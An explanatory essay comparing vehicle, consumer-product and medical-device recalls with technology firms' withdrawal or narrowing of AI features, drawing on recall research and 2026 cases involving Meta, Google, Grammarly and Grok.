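# When firms withdraw or narrow AI features after discovered harms

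## Product recalls and the withdrawal of AI features

In a product recall, a manufacturer or a government acts to repair, replace, refund or remove a product that has already been sold and may injure people. Recalls are common. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 891 vehicle recalls covering 29.3 million vehicles in its *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

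Firms face a decision similar to a product recall when one of their artificial intelligence (AI) features turns out to cause harm. On July 7, 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, added an image generator called Muse Image to its Meta AI chatbot. One function let people generate images from public Instagram accounts. Users only had to @-mention an account, Miller (2026) reported in *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*. Privacy critics, including a Hollywood union, objected, and Meta dropped the function the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). An AI feature in Google Earth lasted one day that summer, Stan (2026) wrote in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

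A firm withdraws an AI feature when it removes or pauses it for everyone who could use it. Often a firm takes the milder step of narrowing the feature, restricting who may use it, where, for what requests or at what price. Some of these actions stop most of the harm and others stop little of it. Scholars have studied the same problem in product recalls for decades, asking what prompts recalls, how long firms wait and how many dangerous products are returned. Their findings may help explain what AI firms do, if recalls are similar enough to these actions.

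### How a recall runs

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls of cars, tires and child seats. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household goods such as toys and appliances, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers medical devices. The procedure for cars shows the stages of a recall most clearly.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) starts its search for vehicle safety defects with reports. It receives more than 6,000 complaints a month from the public, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), and manufacturers must send it regular figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints. Staff set aside reports unrelated to safety and rank the rest by severity and frequency. A fault that gives the driver no warning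 counts as more severe. On the agency's generic grid, a potentially fatal fault reaches the top category at the second of five frequency levels if it gives no warning, but only at the fourth if a driver would notice it.

If the evidence is strong enough, NHTSA opens an investigation. Investigators ask the manufacturer for its data and may also run their own inspections and tests. A panel of agency experts reviews the findings, and if it agrees there is a safety defect, the agency writes to the manufacturer to request a recall. Investigations generally end within 12 months, according to NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*. Most recalls happen without an investigation, because the manufacturer finds the problem and decides to act before the agency is involved.

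Once a manufacturer knows of a safety defect, or should have known, it has five working days to file a report with NHTSA, so it cannot delay the deadline by declining to investigate. The report, which NHTSA publishes, covers how and when the firm found the defect, how many vehicles may have it, the danger it poses and what the firm plans to do. Within 60 days of filing, the manufacturer must also write to owners, in an envelope marked as a safety recall. If the parts are not ready, it sends an interim letter and then a second one when they are.

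The remedy is free, and the manufacturer may choose between repair, replacement and a refund minus depreciation. NHTSA found that 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy available within about two months. Those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles, so owners in large recalls tended to wait longer.

The last stage of a recall is completion. Owners don't have to bring their cars in, and many never do. The completion rate is the share of recalled products that owners have repaired or return. For vehicle recalls begun from 2014 to 2024, the average rate for each year's recalls was between 61.5% and 73.4%. Manufacturers report the rate to NHTSA for at least six quarters.

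The other two agencies use the word "recall" loosely. CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall* explains that staff apply it to any corrective action, even a public notice, because people respond to the word. A company must tell CPSC about a possible hazard within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. It can then enter a "Fast Track" program, in which it starts the recall within 20 working days and CPSC staff ordinarily make no finding on whether the product was defective.

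The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* distinguishes a correction, in which the firm fixes the device where people use it, from a removal, in which the firm takes it away. Changing a device's settings or its label can count as a recall. The FDA grades each recall by the danger to health and closes it only when satisfied that the device is no longer hazardous.

### Voluntary and mandated recalls

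Most recalls are voluntary, meaning that the firm decides to make them rather than being ordered to by a government agency. Device makers usually recall their products voluntarily, and the FDA issues an order only when a firm fails to act on a risk to health. NHTSA can also order a recall, but the manufacturer may challenge the order in federal court, where the agency has to prove that the defect exists and affects safety. Until the court rules, the manufacturer does not have to repair anything, although it may have to tell owners about the dispute.

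Many voluntary recalls follow official pressure. NHTSA classes a vehicle recall as "influenced" when the manufacturer conducts it at the agency's urging, during or after an investigation. In 2025, 102 of the 891 vehicle recalls were influenced, but they covered 14.8 million vehicles, slightly more than the other 789 combined. In 2024, influenced recalls made up 4% of recalls and covered 30% of the vehicles. Influenced recalls may be larger simply because investigators pick the defects that affect the most vehicles, so these figures don't prove that pressure makes recalls larger.

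The label also doesn't reflect some of the pressure from regulators. NHTSA counted 966 recalls and 88 formal investigations in 2019, and explained that its informal discussions with manufacturers often led them to recall without a formal investigation. An AI firm's account of why it withdrew a feature deserves the same caution, since a withdrawal it describes as voluntary may have followed a regulator's letter.

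When a car is recalled, the manufacturer must file the same public report on the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy, whether the manufacturer or NHTSA made the decision. NHTSA then monitors the result. An AI firm, by contrast, can often remove a chatbot function without explaining the decision to anyone.

### What an AI feature consists of

An AI feature is built around a model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted so that the model turns a request into text, an image or some other output. With each request, the model also receives the firm's written instructions on how to behave. Filters, often smaller models, check both requests and outputs. The user sees only the interface, such as a chat box or a button in a photo app. Many firms also let other companies' software send requests to the same model through a programming interface.

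An access route is any way of reaching a capability, such as a website, an app, a button, a programming interface or a downloaded copy of the weights. Removing a button closes one route but may leave the model available through several others. Muse Image accepts photos as input, so the protection Meta's decision gave people with public Instagram accounts depends partly on whether a user could still save someone's picture and upload it by hand.

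A firm can change a feature in several ways, and each has its own gaps.

- **Removal** takes the feature away with no plan to restore it.
- **A pause** takes it away for a time. It counts as a withdrawal while it lasts, and the firm may end it before fixing anything.
- **Rollback** replaces the current version of a model or feature with an earlier one. It is quick, but it helps only if the earlier version lacked the defect, and it brings back whatever faults the update had cured.
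- **Filtering** blocks certain requests or outputs. Users can often get around a filter by rewording a request, and a strict filter also refuses harmless ones.
- **An age limit** is only as good as the firm's means of checking ages.
- **A payment requirement** cuts the number of users and ties each to a payment record, but the harmful function stays on sale, as critics pointed out when xAI limited image generation by its chatbot Grok on X to paying subscribers in January 2026.
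- **A country restriction** protects people in that country, and only to the extent that users there do not disguise their location. The harm continues elsewhere.

Country limits on AI features have a counterpart in car safety rules. A manufacturer that recalls a model abroad must inform NHTSA within five working days and explain why it has not recalled similar vehicles in the United States.

### Hosted AI and physical goods

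Most AI features rely on a model that runs on the firm's own servers and that users reach over the internet. This accounts for most of the differences between withdrawing an AI feature and recalling a product.

| | Physical product | Hosted AI feature |
|---|---|---|
| Where the product is | With its owners | On the firm's servers |
| Who has to act | The firm and each owner | The firm alone |
| Direct cost of taking it back | Parts, labor or shipping for every unit | Close to nothing; the firm loses use and revenue |
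| Time from decision to effect | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours |
| Usual form of the defect | A faulty part or design | A tendency that shows in some outputs |
| Evidence of a fix | Inspection of the repaired part | Repeated tests on many requests |

Some carmakers now correct software defects over the air, which puts those recalls closer to the right-hand column. For most goods the gap remains wide, so an incomplete recall and a failure to withdraw a hosted feature need different explanations. When a third of recalled cars stay unrepaired, the reason may be a missing part or an owner who threw away the letter. A firm that leaves a harmful hosted feature running faces no such logistical obstacle. It may not know of the harm, may disagree about it, or may want to keep the revenue. A firm can also restore a hosted feature as fast as it removed it.

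Defects in an AI model are harder to repair than defects in a car. An engineer can find and replace a cracked steering component, while a model's tendency to give dangerous advice arises from a great many weights that training adjusts together. Further training to suppress that tendency can alter other behavior. The tendency also appears only some of the time, which makes a fix hard to test. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests and receives ten million requests a day, it gives about 100 dangerous answers daily. A tester who tries 1,000 typical requests has roughly a 1% chance of seeing at least one, and would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance. A firm can therefore see no failures when testing a fix that leaves most of the problem in place.

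Device makers sometimes face a milder version of this difficulty when they know that a group of products has a fault but can't predict which units will fail. The FDA notes that they may then recall the whole lot. Withdrawing an AI feature follows the same logic, while a firm that filters the feature's outputs is assuming it can tell the bad ones from the good.

Withdrawing a model is harder when its developer has published the weights, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove any filters that came with them. The developer also often has no list of who holds a copy. Missing ownership records seriously hinder recalls of physical goods too. NHTSA attributes the low recall completion rates for tires and child seats mostly to poor records of who owns them, since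 states register cars but not car seats.

### Adequate, cosmetic and silent withdrawals

The reach of a recall, withdrawal or narrowing is the share of the identified harm it removes. A withdrawal or narrowing is adequate if it removes most of that harm in every channel the firm controls, it lasts until the firm has tested a fix, and the firm tells the people affected. It is cosmetic if it changes what critics see but leaves most of the harm in place.

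Suppose that of every 100 harmful images from one model, 60 come from a button on a social network, 30 from a separate app and 10 through the programming interface. The firm then removes the button. If the people who used it to make harmful images stop making them, 40 images remain and the removal's reach is 60%. If half of the button's harmful use moves to the app, 70 remain and the reach is 30%. In both cases, journalists who look at the social network will find no harmful images there.

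Neither definition, adequate or cosmetic, depends on the firm's motive, because outsiders can rarely establish why a firm acted and good intentions do not make a weak filter stronger. A firm that cares only about its reputation may remove a feature completely, and a conscientious firm may block only one route to the harm because it sincerely believes no other route matters. Many cases will be neither adequate nor cosmetic. For example, a firm may stop nearly all of the harm by withdrawing a feature but restore it before anyone has tested the fix.

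In a silent withdrawal, a firm removes a feature without saying that harm was the reason. Even if this stops all future harm, it can still be inadequate, because people the feature has already hurt do not learn that they may need to check a medical answer or look for a fake picture of themselves.

A larger withdrawal is not always better. When a manufacturer recalls an implant such as an artificial hip, doctors and patients weigh the risk of removing it against the risk of leaving it in. AI features pose the same kind of choice. A tool that describes photographs may sometimes invent details, but a blind person may also rely on it to read the label on a medicine bottle. A withdrawal is adequate if it deals with the harm, but whether it was worth what users lost is a separate judgment.

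The evidence on both sides of the comparison has large gaps. *Product Recall*, a review of marketing studies by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, found that the research focused heavily on cars, food and consumer goods, with little on drugs or medical devices. The car studies covered only passenger cars, and none of the marketing research used data from regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The review also left out data breaches and service failures, which may resemble the failure of a hosted AI feature more than a defective airbag does.

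The evidence on AI comes mostly from public cases, known through news reports and companies' own statements. Cases that caused an outcry are overrepresented and silent withdrawals are largely missing, so nobody can say what share of harmful features firms withdraw. Sources can disagree even on simple facts. According to Stan, Meta's Instagram tool lasted a week, but dated news reports indicate about three days.

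## What prompts a firm to act

Carmakers start most recalls themselves. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, studied recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. Government-initiated recalls tended to be larger, to involve less hazardous defects, and to affect older models and financially weak firms. Manufacturers were more likely to start a recall if it was inexpensive.

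### The carmaker's calculation

Rupp and Taylor, in *Supplemental Materials*, explain this pattern with a model in which a firm compares the cost of repairs with the compensation it would otherwise pay. Take a car whose defect has a probability *p* of causing an accident, for which the firm would owe the owner *k* dollars. Repairing one car costs *r* dollars, and a share *G* of owners respond to a recall. The probability that the firm is still solvent when the claims arrive is *q*. The firm recalls the car if

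*r* × *G* ≤ *q* × *p* × *k*

The left side is the expected repair bill for each car sold, and the right side is the expected compensation.

Suppose the defect has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost the firm $20,000, so expected compensation is $200 per car. If a repair costs $250 and 70% of owners respond, repairs average $175 per car sold, so a financially sound firm recalls the cars. A firm with a one-in-five chance of bankruptcy expects to pay only $160 in compensation, so it doesn't recall them, although its cars are just as dangerous. If a repair cost $300, the sound firm wouldn't recall them either.

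The calculation assumes that a firm owes nothing to owners who ignore a recall notice. Courts are less strict with these owners, but Rupp and Taylor's conclusions hold as long as ignoring the notice weakens an owner's claim.

In the model, a firm must also pay for an engineering study to learn how dangerous a defect is and what a repair would cost. It pays for the study only if a recall looks likely to pay off, usually when many failures have been reported and the repair looks cheap. A firm may therefore never learn how dangerous a defect is if fixing it would lose money.

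The regulator can fund only some studies. Manufacturers have their own reasons to examine the cars with the worst records, so the regulator does more good by looking at the defects they neglect. This would explain why the government's recalls involve lesser hazards and weaker firms. Older cars also fit the model, because they have fewer years left on the road and recalling them saves the manufacturer less compensation. However, Rupp and Taylor had very incomplete safety records for the recalled cars, so they could check which kinds of recalls the regulator and manufacturers each started, but not the calculation behind those decisions.

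Similar reasoning may apply to owners, who bring a recalled car in if the danger outweighs the time it takes. Owners responded most to newsworthy, hazardous defects in new domestic cars in their first model year. News coverage may help because some owners mistake the recall notice for junk mail or never receive it.

### What gets the regulator's attention

The manufacturer generally receives more complaints about a defect than the regulator does. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh) covers 628 defect investigations that NHTSA opened and 577 that it closed between January 2009 and May 2021. When NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received an average of 44 complaints, and the manufacturer had received an average of 222.

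NHTSA staff score the severity of each complaint about a safety defect from 1 to 5. A complaint that scores 5 is grounds for a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation. Staff pool the lower-scoring complaints and look for further evidence. NHTSA does not require a fixed number of reports before it investigates.

A single severe complaint can be enough to start an investigation, while milder ones must accumulate first. Either way, it can take a long time. The median gap between the first complaint and the opening of an investigation was 567 days, and the longest was almost 16 years. In seven cases, NHTSA opened the investigation before the first complaint associated with it. One of these, into Mazda brakes, began with a high number of warranty claims in the manufacturer's reports to the agency.

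These records show what happened before an investigation but don't test what caused it, and they leave out every defect that NHTSA chose not to investigate. One of those was the faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, which could shut off the engine while the car was moving and keep the airbags from deploying. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) reports that NHTSA considered an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010 after several consumer reports. It decided against one both times because it saw no clear trend and expected the work to take too long and cost too much. By August 2015, the defect had been linked to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

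Of the 577 investigations that NHTSA closed, 309 led to at least one recall. Manufacturers often recalled their cars while the investigation was still open. Çolak and Bray studied consumer complaints about 49 car brands. Damavandi and Astvansh summarize the study as finding that carmakers recalled to stop receiving defect reports, not to preempt a recall they expected the government to order. A recall cost the same whoever started it, so a firm had little to gain by moving before the regulator.

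Çolak and Bray also extracted 48 signals of a defect from the wording of the complaints. All 48 helped predict both voluntary recalls and those the government brought about. Complaints therefore seem to be both evidence that something is wrong and a burden that a firm can end by recalling the product.

### News coverage of car defects

*The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) tested whether press attention makes carmakers act. The study covered 22 car brands in the United States from June 2009 to December 2020. It compared the number of news reports about each brand's safety in a month with the number of vehicles the brand recalled voluntarily the next month, meaning without a prior NHTSA investigation. An increase from one report a month to nine raised the number of recalled vehicles, relative to sales, by 75% of its average. The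 effect was stronger when the reports were more negative.

Bad cars attract both news and recalls, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that news causes recalls. The researchers therefore used changes in a carmaker's coverage that came from scandals at its competitors. These scandals draw reporters to similar brands but in principle give those brands no other reason to recall cars. That reasoning fails if a competitor's scandal reveals a defect in a part that both firms use. A second method, which doesn't depend on competitors' scandals, also found that news increased recalls, but its estimate was about a fifth as large, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

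News coverage increased recalls for severe defects, such as those that could cause a crash, a fire or a death. The study found no such effect for minor defects, but these accounted for only 176 of the 2,122 voluntary recalls, so it had little chance of detecting one. Deaths were not reliably linked to more recalls once the researchers accounted for news coverage. But deaths were linked to more coverage, so severity may influence carmakers partly by making news. By contrast, brands that were the subject of more social media posts about safety recalled slightly fewer vehicles the next month.

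### Campaigns against algorithms

Activists may also push firms to act, but Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) say researchers have neglected such actions by stakeholders as a cause of recalls. More is known about campaigns against algorithms. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) examined 40 such campaigns, 16 of them outside the United States. The targets ranged from chatbots to systems that allocate welfare benefits, and some used hand-written rules rather than machine learning. In 24 cases, at least one organization had stopped developing or using the algorithm because of actual or possible harm.

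The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though some skipped a phase or went through them in a different order. In the *discovery* phase, the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tested a crime-prediction system for more than a year before residents heard of it. Critics then gather evidence in the *diagnosis* phase. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change home care for 1,200 patients.

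Criticism spreads in the *dissemination* phase, and in the *dialogue* phase the owner responds to it or tries to avoid responding. When an Instagram user posted harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive there accused the user of lying, then withdrew the accusation after other users protested. In the *decision* phase, the owner repairs the algorithm, abandons it or leaves it alone, unless a court or lawmakers decide first. The last phase, which the researchers call *death*, covers what happens to the technology and to the people it harmed.

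Seven factors seemed to affect whether an owner abandoned an algorithm and how long this took.

| Factor | Helps bring about abandonment | Slows or prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Who encounters the algorithm | Consumers use it directly | An organization applies it to people who may not know it exists |
| The owner's purpose | The owner states it openly, so critics can dispute it | The purpose is hard to find out |
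| Links to other systems | It stands alone, as a chatbot does | Other processes depend on it |
| Public notice | The owner announces it before using it | The public finds out months or years later |
| Access for testing | Outsiders can run tests on it | Outsiders lack access or realistic data |
| Visibility of criticism | Posts go viral or the press reports the problem | The owner deals with critics in private |
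| Law and oversight | Lawmakers ban the use outright | Critics have to win in court under older laws |

Owners abandoned algorithms in consumer products faster than algorithms that organizations used to make decisions about people. Consumers can see when a chatbot has insulted them, but someone whose benefits fall may not know that an algorithm made the decision, or which facts about them it used.

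Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. When courts or agencies enforced existing law against an unwilling owner, the process took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement. New laws that banned a use outright worked faster than lawsuits.

Dropping an algorithm seldom undid its earlier decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, no employer reconsidered the applicants its algorithm had rejected, and officials did not reopen child welfare cases. But after students protested, British exam boards replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments, and the Dutch government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. In Arkansas, three people whose care an algorithm had cut received $460,000 in a settlement,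 while hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the way Johnson and colleagues chose cases favors famous campaigns, though it is a sensible way to learn what campaigns look like. They found candidates through earlier research, three AI incident databases, conversations with experts and web searches. They then chose cases that covered a range of fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes. The researchers compared the cases by close reading, without statistical tests that could separate one factor from another. They suspect that some owners also had unstated motives, such as pressure from shareholders.

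### Three AI features that firms withdrew in 2026

Recent withdrawals of consumer AI features fit the faster pattern. The people at risk from Meta's Instagram image function were the users whose public accounts it drew on. The Straits Times reported that Meta had included them automatically, so anyone who objected had to opt out. People could discover the problem without an investigation. The actor Hannah Einbinder pointed out on Instagram that the setting was already on and urged people to turn it off. On July 9 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA gave its members the same advice and called the design "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment."

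Meta dropped the feature on July 10, three days after launch. It said it had meant to give people control over their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark." The criticism was mostly about what the feature made possible, and Meta acted before anyone had shown how much damage the feature had done.

Google moved even faster in early August, when it withdrew an image generator from Google Earth less than a day after adding it. The tool let users place invented scenes on real satellite and aerial imagery. Google had expected people to picture building plans or reconstruct historical sites. *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* (Hong, 2026) reported that users instead made images of false military bases, disasters that never happened and refugees near the US–Mexico border. The likely victims were people who might mistake these pictures for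 real ones. The online research specialist Henk van Ess also described a less direct danger, that an official can dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI once everyone knows such a tool exists.

Google told Hong that the images had not appeared in other people's view of Google Earth and carried watermarks identifying them as AI-generated, but only software could read those watermarks. The company acknowledged that some images appeared to break its rules and said it was withdrawing the feature "while implementing stronger guardrails." That makes the withdrawal a pause, although Google did not say whether the feature would return.

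Superhuman, the company that owns the writing assistant Grammarly, launched Grammarly's Expert Review in August 2025 to give users feedback "inspired by" experts in a subject. It wronged those experts by representing them without giving them a say. Authors, journalists and academics objected, according to the trade site CoinGeek, and on March 11, 2026, Superhuman set up an inbox through which writers could ask to be left out. This put the burden on the experts and did not end the criticism, so the company disabled the feature.

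A Superhuman product director said, as Meta later would, that the company had "missed the mark." Chief executive Shishir Mehrotra apologized and promised a version in which experts would choose whether to take part. If the wrong was using experts without their consent, it began when Expert Review launched, about seven months before Superhuman offered an opt-out.

### Does visibility matter more than severity?

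All three firms acted after public criticism, and none was responding to a documented serious injury. Firms may respond to how visible a harm is rather than how bad it is. The best evidence comes from cases in which the harm stayed much the same while public attention grew. Oregon's child welfare agency had been running a trial of a risk-prediction algorithm for four years when the Associated Press published a story about it. A US senator contacted the agency about racial bias, and within two weeks of the story the agency had decided to stop the trial. Zoom users noticed that its virtual backgrounds worked less well for people with darker skin, but the company did not respond until one complaint on Twitter went viral.

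Severe harm can also last for years without publicity. Arkansas took three years to abandon an algorithm that had sharply cut home care for disabled people, and NHTSA twice failed to act on the General Motors ignition switch defect. But the Arkansas algorithm also differed from a chatbot in that it belonged to a government that wanted it, and officials needed another way to allocate care to replace it.

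Severity still matters, at least for cars. In Rupp and Taylor's results, manufacturers tended to initiate the recalls that involved more hazardous defects, as expected if compensation rises with the harm. News coverage increased recalls only when the defect was severe. In some AI cases the harm is both severe and publicized, as when the companion-chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The evidence supports the narrower claim that publicity can make a firm withdraw a feature before anyone has shown serious harm, and that without publicity even a serious harm may continue for a long time.

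A rival explanation for the three quick withdrawals is that they cost the firms little. For a hosted AI feature, lost profit would replace the repair bill on the left side of Rupp and Taylor's inequality. If a feature earns almost nothing, even a small risk of compensation or bad publicity is enough to justify dropping it. Meta, Google and Superhuman each removed an addition to a product that people already used for other reasons, and Meta's and Google's additions were only days old. Two other findings fit this explanation. Carmakers were more likely to start inexpensive recalls, and owners gave up stand-alone algorithms more easily than ones that other systems depended on.

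Visibility and low cost would both lead firms to quickly drop new consumer features that attract criticism, so these three cases don't show which explanation is right. A better test would be a feature that earns a lot of money and causes a widely publicized harm. Grok's image generator may be one, since xAI kept it on X for paying subscribers instead of withdrawing it. That fits the cost explanation, but one case is weak evidence, and outsiders don't know how much xAI earned from the images. Superhuman's behavior fits both explanations, since it tried the cheaper remedy first and dropped the feature only when the criticism continued.

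The comparison also leaves out harms that nobody publicized. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful AI features make the news, and firms withdraw 15 of those 20. If they also withdraw 60 of the other 80 without saying why, the rate is 75% in both groups and publicity makes no difference. If they withdraw none of the 80, firms are withdrawing only publicized features. A researcher who relies on news reports can't tell these cases apart, because both show 15 withdrawals out of 20.

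The study of car news is less exposed to this problem because carmakers must report every recall to NHTSA, whether or not a journalist notices. Its data include about 800 monthly records in which a brand had no safety news, so they also show what carmakers did without that coverage. The recall data still omit defects that never led to a recall.

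## How long firms wait

The report that a carmaker files with NHTSA for each recall must include "a chronology of all principal events" behind the decision. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2021) used these chronologies to measure time to recall, the number of days between a firm first learning of a defect and deciding to recall. It covered 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers from 2009 to 2018. The chronologies are free text, and 12 research assistants spent four months searching 82,785 files for the dates.

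### Measuring the delay

The researchers treat the first date in a chronology as the day the firm became aware of the defect. In one case, a supplier told General Motors on April 28, 2015, about a problem with a machine that assembled steering parts. GM opened an investigation three days later and decided on June 26 to issue a recall, 59 days after the supplier's report.

The average was 282 days. Manufacturers' averages ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Times varied even more within a single company. GM averaged 160 days over 198 recalls, but its fastest took 5 days and its slowest 2,581, or about seven years.

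Larger recalls took longer, averaging 125 days for fewer than 100 vehicles and 571 days for more than 500,000. Recalls that NHTSA had influenced also took longer than voluntary ones in nine of the ten years. In 2011, they averaged 776 days, compared with 269 days for voluntary recalls.

Astvansh and colleagues suggest that NHTSA may step in after a manufacturer has "dragged its feet." But a firm that recalls its cars within a month leaves the agency little time to get involved, so slow recalls are more likely to be classed as influenced by the agency, whatever caused the delay. Influenced recalls also tend to be large, and large recalls are slow anyway.

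All these figures depend on manufacturers honestly reporting when they first knew of a defect. They have a reason to give a later date, because NHTSA can fine a firm that reports a known defect late. The researchers searched 1.6 million consumer complaints to NHTSA for any that described a recalled defect before the firm said it knew. They found such complaints for only 21 recalls. In June 2011, for example, a Mazda owner reported that the screws holding a door latch had fallen out, but Mazda's chronology for that defect begins in May 2013. Using the complaint dates instead adds just 4.5 days to the overall average.

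That check is reassuring, but it can't detect complaints that went only to the manufacturer, which usually receives far more of them than NHTSA does. The true delays are therefore probably somewhat longer than the chronologies indicate.

The choice of starting date can also reverse a ranking. Eilert and colleagues (2017) measured from the day NHTSA opened an investigation, and Toyota was fastest, averaging 214 days. In the chronologies, Toyota averaged 429 days, among the longest. If a firm learns of a defect 300 days before an investigation opens and recalls the cars 200 days after it opens, Eilert's method gives 200 days and the chronology gives 500. All 201 recalls in Eilert's sample followed an investigation, so the sample also left out the recalls that Toyota started without one.

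Hora and colleagues' (2011) study of toy recalls used a third starting point, the day the product first went on sale, because its data did not include the dates when firms learned of the problems. News reports about AI features usually contain only enough information to measure from launch. Grammarly's Expert Review ran for seven months before Superhuman disabled it, but that figure measures how long the feature was in use, not how long Superhuman knew that experts objected.

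### Defects that take longer to investigate

Some delay is the time it takes to find out what is wrong. *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry* (Ni and Huang, 2018) examined recalls by the six largest carmakers in the United States from 2000 to 2012. Firms took longer to issue a recall if the first report came from outside the company, if a supplier was responsible, if the flaw was in the design rather than the manufacturing, or if the recall involved more models. Firms with more past recalls were quicker.

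Difficulty of diagnosis could explain most of these results. A customer usually reports a symptom, while a factory inspector may already have the faulty part. Firms can often trace manufacturing flaws, but not design flaws, to one machine or batch. The supplier result is less certain. In the data of Astvansh and colleagues, recalls whose chronologies mentioned a supplier were faster than the others in six of the ten years, but a chronology can mention a supplier that wasn't to blame.

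Eilert and colleagues found that, among recalls that followed an investigation, carmakers took longer when the defect was more severe. Severity may make a firm more likely to start a recall itself, as Rupp and Taylor found, without making it act sooner.

Several things that slow a car recall also apply to a harmful tendency in an AI model. Users often notice the problem first, it can't be traced to a faulty batch, and it can appear in every product that uses the model. However, an AI firm can switch off a hosted feature before it understands the cause, while a carmaker that doesn't know the cause may not know which cars to recall or how to repair them.

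### Waiting for a competitor to go first

Firms may also hold back a recall they are ready to make. Mukherjee, Ball, Wowak and colleagues (2021), in *Hiding in the Herd*, analyzed 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% occurred in clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. In a more recent example, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves in August 2017, and within days Honda announced a fuel tank recall and Chrysler an oil hose recall, according to Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*.

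To find the clusters, the researchers used a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In simplified form, the expected rate of recalls on day *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ(*t*) + Σ θ e^(−ω(*t* − *s*))

Here μ(*t*) is the rate expected without any influence from competitors. The sum covers competitors' recent recalls, each made on an earlier day *s*. Each one raises the rate by up to θ, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. The relative size of the two terms indicates whether a recall was probably a leader, which began a cluster, or a follower.

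Leaders lost more on the stock market than followers. From the day before a recall to five days after it, the average abnormal return was −0.89% for leaders and −0.22% for followers. An abnormal return is the change in a firm's share price beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. The study's summary describes the leaders' penalty as up to 67% larger, but 0.89 is about four times 0.22, so that figure may be the difference between the two returns, 0.67 percentage points.

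For a carmaker worth $30 billion, 0.67 points is about $200 million. That could tempt a firm to wait, but the difference had almost disappeared 25 days after the recall, and followers gained less the longer they waited after the leader's recall. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) studied a later period, 2010 to 2015, and similarly found that recalling after competitors helped a firm, with diminishing returns.

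George Ball, a co-author of the clustering study, said in a statement from the Kelley School of Business that carmakers were "either consciously or unconsciously" delaying announcements to hide behind others. He noted that 31% of Toyota's recalls set off a cluster, compared with 5% to 9% for other firms. Toyota's strong reputation for quality might make its recalls especially good cover.

Clusters can have other causes, including chance. Recalls occurred every 5.6 days on average over the 48 years, so a 34-day period would contain about six on average. A typical cluster had between eight and nine. The Hawkes model allows the background rate to differ between firms and from quarter to quarter, but the case for clustering depends on how well it captures those differences.

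Shared suppliers are another possible cause, since a supplier may sell the same faulty part to several carmakers. Astvansh and colleagues found that 47% of recalls involved a supplier. But in the clustering study, only 81 of the 266 clusters contained a follower that recalled the same type of component as the leader, so shared parts can't explain most clusters. Even firms with the same contaminated ingredient may recall at different times. After the Peanut Corporation of America sold tainted peanuts, one customer more than 2,000 miles away took over a month to clear them from its production lines and issue a recall, according to Food Safety News' *Study finds FDA data shows recall response time is affected by distance* (2019).

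Attention is harder to rule out as the cause of the clusters. A major recall may lead NHTSA or journalists to look at similar cars, and the study of car news found that scandals at competitors increased a brand's own recalls. If attention is the cause, the leader's recall makes followers act sooner instead of giving them cover they were waiting for. The results for Toyota fit either explanation, because a Toyota recall probably attracts more attention and also provides better cover.

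The clustering study records when firms announced recalls but not when they learned of the problem, so it can't show whether followers wait for another firm's recall to give them cover. The chronologies allow a better test. If followers do wait, they should have a longer unexplained gap than leaders between finishing their investigation and deciding to recall.

Even if firms wait for a competitor's recall to draw attention away from their own, this accounts for little of the total delay. Recall clusters form after gaps of about 16 days, so a firm would usually find a competitor to follow within weeks, whereas the average time to recall is 282 days.

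The clustering researchers want NHTSA to publish awareness dates, as the FDA does for drugs and medical devices. Roddel quotes one of them, Kaitlin Wowak, as saying that NHTSA doesn't require firms to provide these dates. The chronologies usually do contain them, but only as text, which NHTSA told Astvansh and colleagues was too hard to analyze. Ball asks more specifically for a separate, searchable date for each recall.

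### When delay pays

For a carmaker that keeps selling a model after discovering a defect, protecting later sales is a stronger reason to delay a recall than investors' reaction. *Before It's Too Late* (2021) models the timing of a recall for a profit-maximizing firm whose sales start slowly, speed up as buyers influence one another, and then level off. A recall brings bad publicity that reduces later sales. Waiting protects those sales, but every defective car sold in the meantime adds to the eventual cost, and the regulator may penalize the delay.

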